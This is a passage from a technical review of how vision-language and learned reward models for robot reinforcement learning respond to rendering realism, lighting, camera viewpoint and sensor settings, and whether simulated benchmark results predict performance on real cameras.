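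The models also differed in more than size. One of the smaller models came from the original CLIP project, and the other three came from a later project that used a different collection of pictures. Still, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports the same trend in other environments, where larger image encoders gave better rewards.

The kneeling results suggest that in 2023 neither model size nor the scene's appearance was enough on its own. The largest model reached only 36 percent in the original scene, and the smaller models failed even in the improved scene. The researchers did not test the smaller models in both scenes, so it is unknown whether a larger model needs realistic rendering less.

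### Is distance from the training data the explanation?

Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the benefit of realistic images to their similarity to CLIP's training images. *FuRL* (2024) likewise attributes inaccurate rewards mainly to differences between a model's training data and the simulated task, and argues that a larger model can reduce the problem but probably not remove it. This explanation is plausible, but neither study measured how much its images differed from the training data or checked whether that difference predicted the errors.

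Results from very abstract scenes partly fit this explanation. In *ARM-FM* (2025), agents trained on CLIP's reward made no progress in any of the tested MiniGrid tasks, even with goal-baseline regularisation. The prompts explained what the shapes meant, for example that the red triangle was the agent, so a lack of description did not cause the failure. But the tasks also required the agent to open doors and reach particular rooms, and CLIP may judge such spatial relations poorly in any rendering style.

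Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of their game-like environments, which should have made the images familiar. In Minigrid, only 70 to 73 percent of the rewards the tuned models gave were correct, which the researchers attribute to its abstract, cartoonish look. In Crafter, a survival game drawn in flat pixel art, 98 percent were correct. Crafter isn't photorealistic either, so lack of realism alone can't explain the gap. Its images do show recognisable trees, water and animals, while Minigrid draws its agent as a triangle.

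Rewording the prompt can also make it match the image more closely. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* found that prompt wording strongly affected how well agents performed. Its researchers suggest that a caption such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" suits CLIP better than a command to open an app, because CLIP learned from captions. Rewording is easier than redrawing the scene, but it can only help if the encoder recognises what the screenshot shows.

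The strongest evidence that the renderer matters comes from models that don't produce rewards. *VoLo* (2026) reports that several object detectors and pointing models trained almost entirely on real images failed on scenes from MuJoCo but worked on scenes from Isaac Sim, which used path tracing, a method that follows light as it bounces between surfaces. The failures recurred in several MuJoCo benchmarks, so one badly drawn set of objects is a less likely cause. However, the Isaac Sim scenes contained different objects and layouts, so this was not a paired comparison.

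A better test would be to render the same labelled poses in four ways, combining high or low contrast with realistic or cartoonish surfaces. If higher contrast improved the rewards in both styles and realism did not improve them, the training-data explanation would be much less plausible.

### Do newer models still need realistic images?

In June 2026, Ateş and colleagues still considered raw MuJoCo images too unreliable, even though their encoder, PE-Core-bigG, came out two years after the CLIP experiments. They redrew the scene with a bright red cube, a wooden table and a grey background, then adjusted the lights for contrast. Some of these changes were more for legibility than for realism. They used the same look for every method, so their results don't show how much the changes helped.

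The results show that redrawing the scene is not enough on its own. When one sentence described the whole task, the arm never learned to grasp and lift the cube. It succeeded about 98 percent of the time with separate sentences for approaching, aligning and grasping, and a small network that chose between them. The reward from the single sentence had barely changed during the early part of the task, when nothing in the picture yet looked like a lifted cube.

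Experiments by Koussios and colleagues suggest that a plain picture can contain enough information for a useful reward. They briefly trained a small CLIP model on MountainCar's true reward, changing only 0.2 percent of its parameters, and don't mention adding textures. With the adapted model providing the reward, a policy partly solved the task. Without this training, the same small model failed even on CartPole. The plain drawing may therefore be less of an obstacle than the encoder's lack of training on it.

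Two studies show that generative vision-language models, which unlike CLIP answer questions in words, can give useful rewards for simulated or generated images. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) asked such a model which of two simulator images better fitted the task, then trained a reward model on the answers. The resulting policies did as well as policies trained on the true preferences in every task except folding cloth, and better than policies trained directly on image-text scores. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL judged success in generated robot videos better than a classifier fine-tuned on one demonstration per task. Neither study compared plain rendering with realistic rendering.

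*ENACT* (2025) did make that comparison, on a task close to judging progress. Its researchers gave GPT-5 mini and the open model InternVL3.5-241B shuffled images of household activities and a list of the actions in order, and asked for the images in the right order. In a second version, the models had to order the actions instead. The researchers rendered the scenes in four styles:

- ray tracing with reflections and several lighting effects switched off
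- standard ray tracing
- path tracing
- simulator frames that an image generator had turned into realistic photographs

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles. InternVL3.5 also did about as well on real videos as in simulation. When it ordered images for three-step activities, it got 80 percent of the steps right on real video and 76 percent in simulation. For ten-step activities, it got 26 percent right on real video and 25 percent in simulation.

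This is the best evidence that newer models depend less on realism, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five points. Each comparison used only 50 questions per activity length and question type, and the researchers used an unpaired statistical test even though every style had the same questions. A paired test would have been more sensitive. The researchers did detect a 13-point drop when they raised the camera by half a metre, so an effect as large as the humanoid's 55 points should have been obvious.

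Even the crudest style in *ENACT* was far more detailed than the original MountainCar drawing. A model can also rank images correctly while its scores shift enough to change what a policy learns.

*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) found a similar result for robot policies. Replacing simulated backgrounds with real ones and matching object textures to real photographs had only a limited effect on the policies it tested. Those policies had trained on robot data, though, so the result is weak evidence about an encoder trained only on captioned pictures.

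Together, the later studies suggest that large current models gain little when an already detailed renderer becomes more realistic. They provide much weaker evidence that these models can work without recognisable objects, because none of them trained policies on a current model's reward with both a bare drawing and a realistic scene.

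## How far do rewards move when light, viewpoint or sensor changes?

The widest test of rewards under changed light and cameras is in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. Its researchers took recordings of expert executions, changed the lighting or the camera, and measured how far the average reward moved. Some recordings came from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and others from real robots. They compared four reward models:

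- DiTaR, their own, which gives a reward when recent frames fit a learned model of the task better than they did a few frames earlier
- ReWiND, which estimates progress from the video and a written instruction
- Diffusion Reward, which scores how certain a video generator is about the next frames
- VIPER, which scores how likely a video model finds them

The table gives the size of the change in average reward, in percent, whether up or down.

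| Reward model | MetaWorld: heavy lighting change | MetaWorld: camera pose shift | MetaWorld: 8° camera turn | Real: heavy lighting change | Real: camera pose shift | Real: 8° camera turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | 19.4 | 24.3 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| ReWiND | 30.1 | 59.5 | 55.0 | 10.2 | 60.8 | 30.0 |
| Diffusion Reward | 39.3 | 42.8 | 44.7 | 21.0 | 32.3 | 34.7 |
| VIPER | 49.7 | 44.6 | 40.9 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 16.1 |

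The four models rank the same in simulation and on real video by how far the lighting change moves their rewards. Two unrelated rankings would match one time in 24. The sizes of the shifts match much less well. DiTaR's reward moved 12 times as far in simulation as on real video, and VIPER's moved 1.7 times as far.

The order only partly holds under the camera changes. DiTaR's reward still moves least, but under the pose shift VIPER's reward moves slightly more than Diffusion Reward's in simulation and much less on real video. Anyone choosing between those two on the simulated result would have picked Diffusion Reward, which moved more on real video.

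DiTaR's lead warrants some caution because its developers designed the test and trained the rival models. The rivals learned from expert videos of the simulated tasks, while 95 percent of DiTaR's training video came from real robots. This exposure to real footage may explain part of its lead on such footage. The changes to light and camera were also synthetic.

### What the percentages leave out

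These percentages depend partly on each model's reward scale. A log-probability can fall by more than 100 percent, while a progress score that runs from 0 to 1 can't. When the researchers enlarged a simulated video of a button press by a factor of 1.25, the average reward changed by 314.1 percent for VIPER, 42.2 percent for ReWiND, 33.5 percent for Diffusion Reward and 1.4 percent for DiTaR. The table doesn't show the direction of these changes. Enlarging the picture lowered VIPER's reward and raised Diffusion Reward's.

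A large change in the average reward can be harmless. In the button example, ReWiND's reward was lower throughout but still rose as the press went on, so a policy might learn much the same behaviour from it. A small percentage change can matter because, before training a policy, the researchers subtract a fixed average from each reward and divide by a fixed standard deviation. If a model's rewards average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a change of 1.6 percent is 1.6 standard deviations.

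The researchers' frame-scrambling tests are a better guide to the size of these shifts, because they show how the same model reacts to a change in the task. On MetaWorld, three kinds of scrambling lowered DiTaR's average reward by 19 to 29 percent, and the changes in appearance shifted it by 19 to 28 percent. Turning the camera by 8° therefore affected DiTaR's reward about as much as scrambling the frames did.

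Both effects were smaller on real video, where scrambling changed DiTaR's reward by 3 to 7 percent and appearance changed it by 2 to 4 percent. The reward may look steady there partly because it moves less in general, although repeating frames lowered it by 26.4 percent in a separate test on 16 real episodes. ReWiND does worse on this comparison because changes in appearance moved its average reward on MetaWorld by 30 to 60 percent, while two of the three scrambles hardly affected it and the third lowered it by 15.9 percent.

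All these recordings show experts, so we can't tell from them whether a change of light would make a failure score higher than a success. The researchers trained policies on real demonstrations labelled with each model's rewards, but not on rewards from the altered images. The policies' success rates followed the order of the lighting test: 83 percent for DiTaR, 43 for ReWiND, 27 for Diffusion Reward and 17 for VIPER. But in MetaWorld, policies trained with VIPER succeeded more often than those trained with Diffusion Reward (40 against 13 percent), the reverse of their order in the lighting test, so sensitivity to light explains at most part of the differences in success.

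### Turning or replacing the camera

The DiTaR paper also tests a series of synthetic camera turns on ManiSkill, another set of simulated robot tasks, but compares only DiTaR and ReWiND there.

| Camera turn | 4° | 8° | 16° | 24° | 32° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND's reward change as a multiple of DiTaR's | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Videos in which DiTaR's reward changed less | 82% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

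DiTaR's advantage appears at every angle and in most individual videos, so it isn't due to a few extreme cases, though it doesn't grow steadily with the angle.

Warping an image can reproduce a pure rotation of the camera almost exactly, except for a strip at the edge that the original camera never recorded. It can't reproduce a sideways move as accurately, because near objects shift more than far ones. The second-camera test on ManiSkill covers sideways moves, because the simulator rendered the same execution from another position. DiTaR's average reward changed by 3.2 percent and ReWiND's by 18.5 percent. In one video of a robot pushing a T-shaped block, the changes were 0.4 percent for DiTaR and 29.0 percent for ReWiND.

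In *AnyviewMeter*, Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) independently tested *Robometer*, a widely used model, by comparing its progress estimates with the simulator's record of the true state. On a task of picking up a cube, estimates from the best camera had a correlation of 0.788. Averaging them with estimates from the worst camera reduced this to 0.434, so the worst camera must have given very poor rewards. Yet the average error within each group of cameras stayed between 0.19 and 0.22, which shows that averaging over cameras can hide one whose rewards would ruin training.

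They also fine-tuned *Robometer* on each task, using cameras up to 90° to either side, and tested it from angles up to 61° beyond that range. Its average error more than doubled for pushing a cube, from 0.074 to 0.163, and nearly doubled for inserting a peg, from 0.059 to 0.112. It did not rise for picking up or stacking cubes. Even for pushing and inserting, the error stayed below that of the model before fine-tuning from the same angles.

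In the cube-picking task, the fine-tuned model's estimates for a single state typically varied across cameras by 0.04 to 0.06 (one standard deviation). This exceeds the 0.03 gap between *Robometer*'s average success scores for the right and wrong drawers, although the two figures come from different tasks and different outputs of the model.

Rewards differ between cameras partly because some views don't clearly show whether the cubes are stacked. In one of the stacking videos, the arm blocks one camera's view of the stack. From some angles, a cube resting on another also looks much like a cube standing behind it.

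Switching cameras during an episode may be worse than using one unusual camera throughout, because the robot may attribute the resulting change in reward to its last movement. *MARVL* reports a test in which the view changed at random every five steps of a correct execution. The reward from an unmodified vision-language model fluctuated drastically, while a fine-tuned encoder gave a consistent reward curve.

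### Four edits to a cloth-folding video

*RARM* covers light, colour, occlusion and viewpoint with much less data, using four edits of a single video of two robot arms folding a shirt. It estimates progress against an unaltered reference demonstration. The progress curves are nearly straight, but the paper gives them only as a graph, so there is no error figure to compare with the DiTaR table.

*RARM* compares each short clip with every clip in the reference and takes the progress value of the best match. A tint that lowers all the similarities equally doesn't change that value as long as the best match still passes a confidence check, so the good result is plausible. But the progress estimate used for the reward can never fall, which helps any successful run look orderly. A failed run under the same glare would be a harder test, because the glare might create a false match with a later stage.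 Training also included random crops and colour changes, which resemble some of the edits.

Another experiment trained policies on a simulated pulling task, using a reference video in which the object differed in colour, shape and texture from the one the robot handled. Over four training runs, two for each of two objects, the policies learned about as well as with an ordinary reference. This is better evidence than the edited video that *RARM* tolerates a change of surface, because the policies had to learn from the rewards. The experiment didn't test changes in light or viewpoint, and the researchers acknowledge that large changes of viewpoint or scene may make *RARM* less robust.

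### Exposure, gain and aperture on a real camera

No published test of a reward model appears to have varied exposure, gain or white balance on a physical camera. The closest evidence concerns image classifiers.

To make the ImageNet-ES data set, Baek, Park and colleagues (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, 2024) built a dark room with a screen, two ceiling lamps and a camera. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on the screen and took about 202,000 photographs of them, with the lamps on and off and with different settings for gain (ISO), shutter speed and aperture (the size of the lens opening). The table shows classification accuracy on the data set's test pictures, in percent.

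| Network | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| OpenCLIP, base size | 94.3 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 92.7 |
| OpenCLIP, huge | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2, giant | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Recorded brightness differs by a factor of more than 160,000 between the darkest and brightest combinations of manual settings, so some photographs contain almost nothing to recognise. The low averages therefore overstate the loss to expect from an ordinary robot camera. The auto-exposure column is more worrying, because many cameras use that mode by default. With auto-exposure, the huge OpenCLIP model lost 16 points and ResNet-50 lost 54. However, the test scene was a bright screen in a dark room, which is unusual for a camera's light meter, so the loss might be smaller on a normally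 lit table.

With auto exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, compared with up to 18.2 points at some fixed settings. Fixing a robot camera's exposure therefore removes one source of variation but can make the images more sensitive to the room's light. With auto exposure, however, the robot's own actions can change the brightness of the image. If it lifts a white object towards the camera, the camera may darken the rest of the frame. If the darker image happened to score higher, the robot could learn to trigger this effect.

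ImageNet-ES also fine-tuned ResNet-50 with two strong methods of digital augmentation, AugMix and DeepAugment. Accuracy on digitally corrupted images rose from 51.7 to 57.4 percent, but accuracy on the real photographs fell slightly, from 50.4 to 49.1 percent. Another ResNet-50 trained with the same two methods did much better on the photographs than the standard network, but it had also been trained on more images. Passing a test with digital tints and glare, as *RARM* did, may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles a real change in exposure.

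Screens emit light, so a lamp changes how they look less than it changes how a cup looks. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed printed pictures instead of a screen, under six lighting conditions. They found that the best camera setting depended on both the network and the scene, and often wasn't the one that looked best to people. Their method takes photographs at several settings and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident. Doing the same with a reward model, by keeping the photograph with the highest reward, would be a mistake because it would tend to select images that the model overrates.

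### Traces of the camera in an embedding

A CLIP reward depends directly on the embedding, and a classifier's accuracy doesn't show how far its embedding moves. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of cameras and image processing in the embeddings of 47 encoders. A simple classifier given only the embeddings could tell which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had. For image-text models such as CLIP, its accuracy could exceed 80 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

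They also photographed 730 objects and scenes from the same angle with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among pictures of other things. Encoders did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph than when they came from the other type. One encoder's accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to below 85 percent. When a match failed, the given photograph's embedding was closer to that of a different object taken with the same type of camera than to that of the same object taken with the other type. The drop in accuracy was largest for image-text models, the family most often used for rewards without further training.

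Camera differences matter most for rewards that compare the robot's view with a picture of the goal. If the goal picture comes from a phone, the mismatch with the robot's camera may lower the similarity for every state, which could be harmless. But if only some of the robot's frames come from a camera like the phone's, the camera can affect which state scores highest.

Ramos and colleagues found this difference with compression. Accuracy fell only slightly when all the stored images had the same compression level and the test image had a different one. For some encoders, it fell much further when the test image had the same compression level as stored images from the wrong categories but not those from the right category. A robot that streams video over an unstable connection could run into the second case, because the compression would change from frame to frame.

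### Blur, compression and white balance

ImageNet-ES can't be used to test motion blur because its pictures are static and a slow shutter only brightens them. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) used digital blur as a substitute when testing vision-language models that operate household devices. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 55 percent of tasks with clean images, 51 percent with severe JPEG compression, and 52, 41 and 39 percent with increasingly strong Gaussian blur.

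Blur therefore did more damage than compression over the tested range. But Gaussian blur softens the whole frame in every direction, whereas motion blur from a moving arm affects only the arm and follows its path. Motion blur could help a reward model detect movement, or it could hide whether the gripper has closed. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests reward models directly, but it uses random pixel noise to stand in for blur, compression and poor light, so it can't separate their effects.

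There is less evidence about white balance than about the other changes. *RARM* tests a constant green tint, but Hu and colleagues measured a colour cast on a real robot that drifted within five seconds. Drift is more troublesome because it can make the reward rise or fall during an episode, whereas a constant tint mostly shifts the reward by a fixed amount. Editing images with one fixed colour doesn't test for this.

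### Is light less harmful than viewpoint?

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released robot policies in a simulator and found that changing the camera reduced success far more than changing the lighting. The policies succeeded in about 97 percent of episodes under normal conditions. Average success was 95.42 percent with changed lighting, about 82 percent with visual noise and 58.26 percent with a changed camera. With the changed camera, success ranged from 40 to 73 percent across policies.

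The changes weren't equally severe. The benchmark takes them from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which moves the camera up to twice as far away or swings it round the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. It also varies the light's colour and direction, the highlights and the shadows. Nobody has defined how large a lighting change is equivalent to a 30-degree camera turn, so part of the gap between the lighting and viewpoint results could come from the choice of settings.

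Other policy tests make that explanation less likely. In *M-WAM*, raising the cameras by 5 cm lowered the comparison policies' scores by 39 to 57 percentage points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by 7 to 12. *RoboLab* (2026) changed light intensity by a factor of 500, and policies still succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of episodes. They depended heavily on the exact position of the wrist camera, but much less on that of the external camera.

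A policy has to turn a position in the image into a movement in the room. If the camera moves and the policy doesn't account for it, the same pixel corresponds to a different place and the gripper closes beside the cup. *M-WAM*'s own policy, whose input included three-dimensional positions recalculated for the new camera, lost only 7 points when the camera moved. This fits the geometric explanation, although that policy also differed from the others in other ways.

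A reward model doesn't need such precise geometry. It has to recognise that the cup is on the shelf, which is visible from many viewpoints, so in principle rewards could tolerate a new viewpoint better than policies do. But a policy can still succeed after a small error in its output. A gripper that arrives 2 mm off may still grasp the cup, and the policy can correct itself at the next step. Training uses the reward value directly, so a small change that favours the wrong outcome can bias thousands of updates. The high success rates of policies under new lighting therefore don't show that rewards are robust to it.

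In the DiTaR table, light moved the average reward less than either camera change for DiTaR, ReWiND and Diffusion Reward, both in simulation and on real video. VIPER showed the opposite pattern in both. On real video, the lighting change moved its reward by 29.5 percent and the camera pose shift moved it by 10.2 percent. The reason may be that a lighting change can alter every patch VIPER scores, whereas a small camera movement leaves many patches nearly unchanged but slightly shifted. If so, lighting tests matter more for rewards based on video prediction than the results for policies suggest.

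## Does a good result in simulation predict a good reward on real cameras?

Simulated tests of a reward model can support three different claims about its use with real cameras. One is that the model will be about as accurate as it was in simulation. A weaker claim is that it will rank the same against other models, even if all of them become less accurate. The third is that a policy that learns from the model's rewards will do the task in reality. Each claim can hold without the others. If every model loses 15 points of accuracy on real images, their ranking stays the same even though their accuracy is lower than in simulation. A policy can also learn its task from a mediocre reward, as long as the errors never favour a wrong outcome.

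### Rewarding DINO and the missing true reward

Krack and colleagues tested *Rewarding DINO* thoroughly in simulation. Its frozen image encoder, DINOv3, has 21 million parameters and turns each of two camera images into a grid of vectors, one per patch, which preserves information about where things are. A small trained network shrinks each vector to four numbers, combines them with a vector for the written goal and outputs a score $s$.

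The training data came from 24 simulated tasks, most of them from the Meta-World+ benchmark: 770 trajectories with about 169,000 distinct steps. Some trajectories followed an expert and others took random actions, so the data include many states that demonstrations miss. During training, the network scores two states of the same task and learns to put them in the right order by minimising

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-y\,(s_0-s_1)/\tau}\right),$$

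where $y$ is 1 if the first state has the higher true reward and −1 if the second does, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to the gap between the scores. The loss never uses the size of the true reward, so the scores have no fixed zero or unit.

On new simulated trajectories, the model ranked more than 80 percent of pairs correctly when the true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalised scale. It did worse on larger differences, because the true reward can drop suddenly while the picture hardly changes, for example when an object slips from the gripper. Its rank correlation with the true reward was much lower on random trajectories than on expert ones. The small calibration errors mentioned earlier were also measured in simulation.

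Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When the model scored a task it hadn't trained on, closing a drawer, accuracy dropped from 93 to 51 percent. Krack and colleagues attribute this drop to the simulator's reward for that task, which is almost all-or-nothing. On random attempts, that reward stays near zero while the model's score keeps varying. On expert attempts, Kendall's tau fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

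The real-robot check covered one task, picking up a cube. The researchers trained the model on a simulated copy of their lab, recorded expert runs on the real arm and plotted the predicted reward beside the camera images. They call this a qualitative evaluation because they had no true reward for the real runs. The plots show that the predicted reward didn't collapse on real images, but they don't measure its accuracy. Because every run was an expert's, the plots also can't show whether a failed grasp would have scored lower.

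In one simulated plot of an expert closing a drawer, the predicted reward started fairly high, fell while the arm moved away and peaked only at the end. The plot also showed the true reward, which let Krack and colleagues see that the model would encourage a robot to back away first. The plots of the real arm show only the predicted reward, without a true reward to compare it with.

Other projects have the same problem because a real room has no stored coordinates from which to compute a true reward, so most researchers use a substitute. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares its model's progress estimates with each frame's position in its recording. The estimates were within 0.2 of that position for 51 percent of frames. However, a robot that pauses halfway through a recording still gains "progress" by this measure. Other researchers ask people to score whole attempts,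 which is more reliable but doesn't assess individual frames. The simulated and real scores therefore often measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of appearance.

### Human scores for real attempts

RoboRewardBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, contains 2,831 videos from 14 kinds of robot, each with a human-verified score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A thousand of the videos come from RoboArena, where people had scored real policies, including many that failed. The others come from a collection of successful demonstrations. To get failures from these, the researchers cut some videos short and gave others a new instruction that the robot had fulfilled only partly or not at all.

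The table shows the average error of six of the 22 vision-language models tested, in points on the five-point scale. Newer versions have since replaced most of the 22. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
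| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The averages hide large differences between laboratories. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of videos from Austin and 1.37 on videos of a PR2 robot in Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models on one set from Berkeley, 0.40, but 1.39 on another set from Berkeley. Even RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained for this job, had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot in Tokyo. These sets differ in robot, task and camera angle, so the spread doesn't measure sensitivity to appearance. It does show that a good score on one laboratory's real videos is a poor predictor of the score on another's, and a simulated score is unlikely to be a better one.

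The artificial failures probably also favour RoboReward, which was trained on failures made in the same way. RoboReward is Qwen3-VL 8B with extra training, which lowered its error by 0.227 on the whole benchmark but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. A smaller version trained without artificial failures had about the same error as the full version on RoboArena (0.797 against 0.806) but a much higher error on the whole benchmark (1.450 against 0.845).

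### Do models keep their order?

*PRM-as-a-Judge* includes RoboPulse, a benchmark that tests models with the same question on simulated and real images. Each of its 1,800 items shows two moments from one recording, and the model must say whether the second shows more progress than the first. People marked the key moments in each recording and kept only stretches of steady progress. The benchmark interpolates the progress values between those moments. In half the items, the moment shown second comes from earlier in the recording, so the right answer is "regression". The step between the two moments is small in 748 items, medium in 500 and large in 552.

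Six hundred items come from three simulators and 800 from four sets of real robot recordings. Another 200 show a handheld gripper, and 200 show human hands. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50. Robo-Dopamine, GVL and VLAC are models that estimate a robot's progress.

| Model | Simulated | Real robot | Handheld gripper | Human hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 99 | 83 | 98 | 90 |
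| GVL | 74 | 69 | 69 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 72 | 63 | 60 | 62 |
| VLAC | 71 | 67 | 72 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65 | 58 | 58 | 53 |
| CLIP, large, comparing images | 64 | 58 | 58 | 56 |
| CLIP, base, comparing images | 61 | 57 | 58 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 58 | 53 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 52 | 56 | 49 |
| CLIP, base, comparing image and text | 46 | 46 | 52 | 48 |
| CLIP, large, comparing image and text | 44 | 49 | 43 | 52 |
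| RoboReward | 22 | 15 | 18 | 21 |

Most models do worse on real robots than in simulation, and Robo-Dopamine drops the most, by 16 points. (Elsewhere *PRM-as-a-Judge* reports different figures for it, 89 percent in simulation and 74 on real robots, without explaining the difference, but the drop is about the same and it still ranks first.) The ranking hardly changes, and 63 of the 66 pairs of models are in the same order on simulated and real images. Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, is 0.98. For the smallest steps it is 0.88 among the 11 models with published results, perhaps because most of them are close to guessing and chance decides their order.

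This is the best available evidence that a ranking of reward models carries over from simulation to real cameras. The lighting test of DiTaR and its three rivals also gave the same order in both settings, but it covered far fewer models. RoboPulse isn't a paired test, though, because its simulated and real items show different tasks and robots. It also contains only successful motion, in forward or reverse order, so a model could do well on it and still reward a robot for opening the wrong drawer.

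RoboReward comes last here even though it leads RoboRewardBench. It gives only five scores, so nearby moments often get the same one, and *PRM-as-a-Judge* attributes the low ranking to these coarse scores. Both benchmarks use real images, but the model ranks differently on them because RoboRewardBench tests how well it judges the final outcome, while this benchmark tests how well it detects small changes along the way.

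The average over real robots also hides a reversal on DROID, a collection of recordings made with Franka arms. There, VLAC was right on 76, 92 and 97 percent of small, medium and large steps, while Robo-Dopamine was right on 67, 63 and 63 percent. Someone with a similar robot who chose Robo-Dopamine because it won in simulation would have lost 9 to 34 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the step size.

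*PRM-as-a-Judge* also added random noise to the images at two levels,

$$\tilde I=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=0.05\ \text{or}\ 0.10,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is drawn separately for every pixel from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the image $I$ runs from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the stronger noise typically shifts a pixel by about 25 units. The table shows accuracy in percent with no noise, weak noise and strong noise.

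| Model | Simulated | Real robot | Handheld gripper | Human hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 89, 88, 84 | 74, 73, 70 | 88, 87, 78 | 81, 76, 68 |
| VLAC | 71, 70, 64 | 68, 71, 63 | 72, 70, 72 | 70, 63, 65 |

Strong noise lowered Robo-Dopamine's score by 5 points in simulation and 4 on real robots, so the simulated test would have predicted the loss on real robots well, but not the larger losses of 10 points with the handheld gripper and 13 with human hands. VLAC's results vary more, and with only 200 items in each of the last two settings, a difference of a few points can easily be chance.

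### Measures from policy evaluation

Researchers who test policies in simulation have standard ways to check whether the results match reality. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which they credit to Kadian and colleagues. If policy $i$ has success rate $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ on the real robot, it is the Pearson correlation

$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}} .$$

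A correlation coefficient near 1 between simulated and real results means that policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality. A constant drop doesn't change the coefficient, so it can be 1 even if every policy scores 30 points lower on the real robot than in simulation.

The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, comes from SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes built to match real robot tests. For each policy, one finds all the policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real gap among them. For $K$ policies on one task,

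$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ \max_{j\ \text{misordered with}\ i}|y_i-y_j| .$$

Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 20 percent of real attempts, and the simulator swaps the ranks of the first two. Their real success rates differ by 0.2, so each contributes 0.2 to the average and the third contributes zero, giving an MMRV of $(0.2+0.2+0)/3\approx0.13$. Swapping the last two instead would give 0.27, because their real success rates differ by twice as much. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports both MMRV and a correlation, since the correlation measures whether the scores agree but doesn't directly test the ranking.

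Some recent correlations between simulated and real results are very high. *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds a real scene in a simulator, tested three policies on two tasks and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, with an MMRV of 0 on both, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the simulator with a network that generates video, and GPT-4o scores the generated attempts. Across eight policies, the Pearson correlation with a real leaderboard was 0.989 and the rank correlation was 0.970. A visual judge can evidently rank policies well when its scores are averaged over many attempts. Ranking policies is easier than giving a reliable reward for each attempt, because errors that affect all policies alike cancel out in the ranking.

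Simulated and real results agreed less closely when researchers varied the scene. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies in three simulators and on real robots under several kinds of change, including visual changes such as blur, contrast and the colour of the light.

| Simulator | Rank correlation, visual changes | MMRV, visual changes | Rank correlation, all changes | MMRV, all changes |
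|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.046 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.188 | 0.58 | 0.060 |

Two unrelated rankings of five policies reach a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in six, so only large differences in this table mean much. VLA-Arena's ranking under visual changes was uncorrelated with the real ranking, though it matched the real ranking perfectly when only the wording of the instructions changed. So a simulator that has proved reliable for one kind of change may be useless for testing changes in lighting and cameras.

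*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how much a developer could lose by trusting such numbers. With $K$ policies, a correlation $r$ guarantees anything about picking the best policy for each task only if $1-r^2<2.92/K$. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing once there are 15 policies. Even 0.995, the highest of 51 correlations in 11 robotics papers, doesn't rule out a loss of 14.4 percentage points of success. These are worst cases, and the typical loss is much smaller. The MMRV gives a tighter limit, because the loss per task is at most $K/2$ times the MMRV when no policies tie for first place in simulation on any task. But even an MMRV of 0 doesn't guarantee picking the best single policy for all tasks together, because the MMRV doesn't compare levels between tasks.

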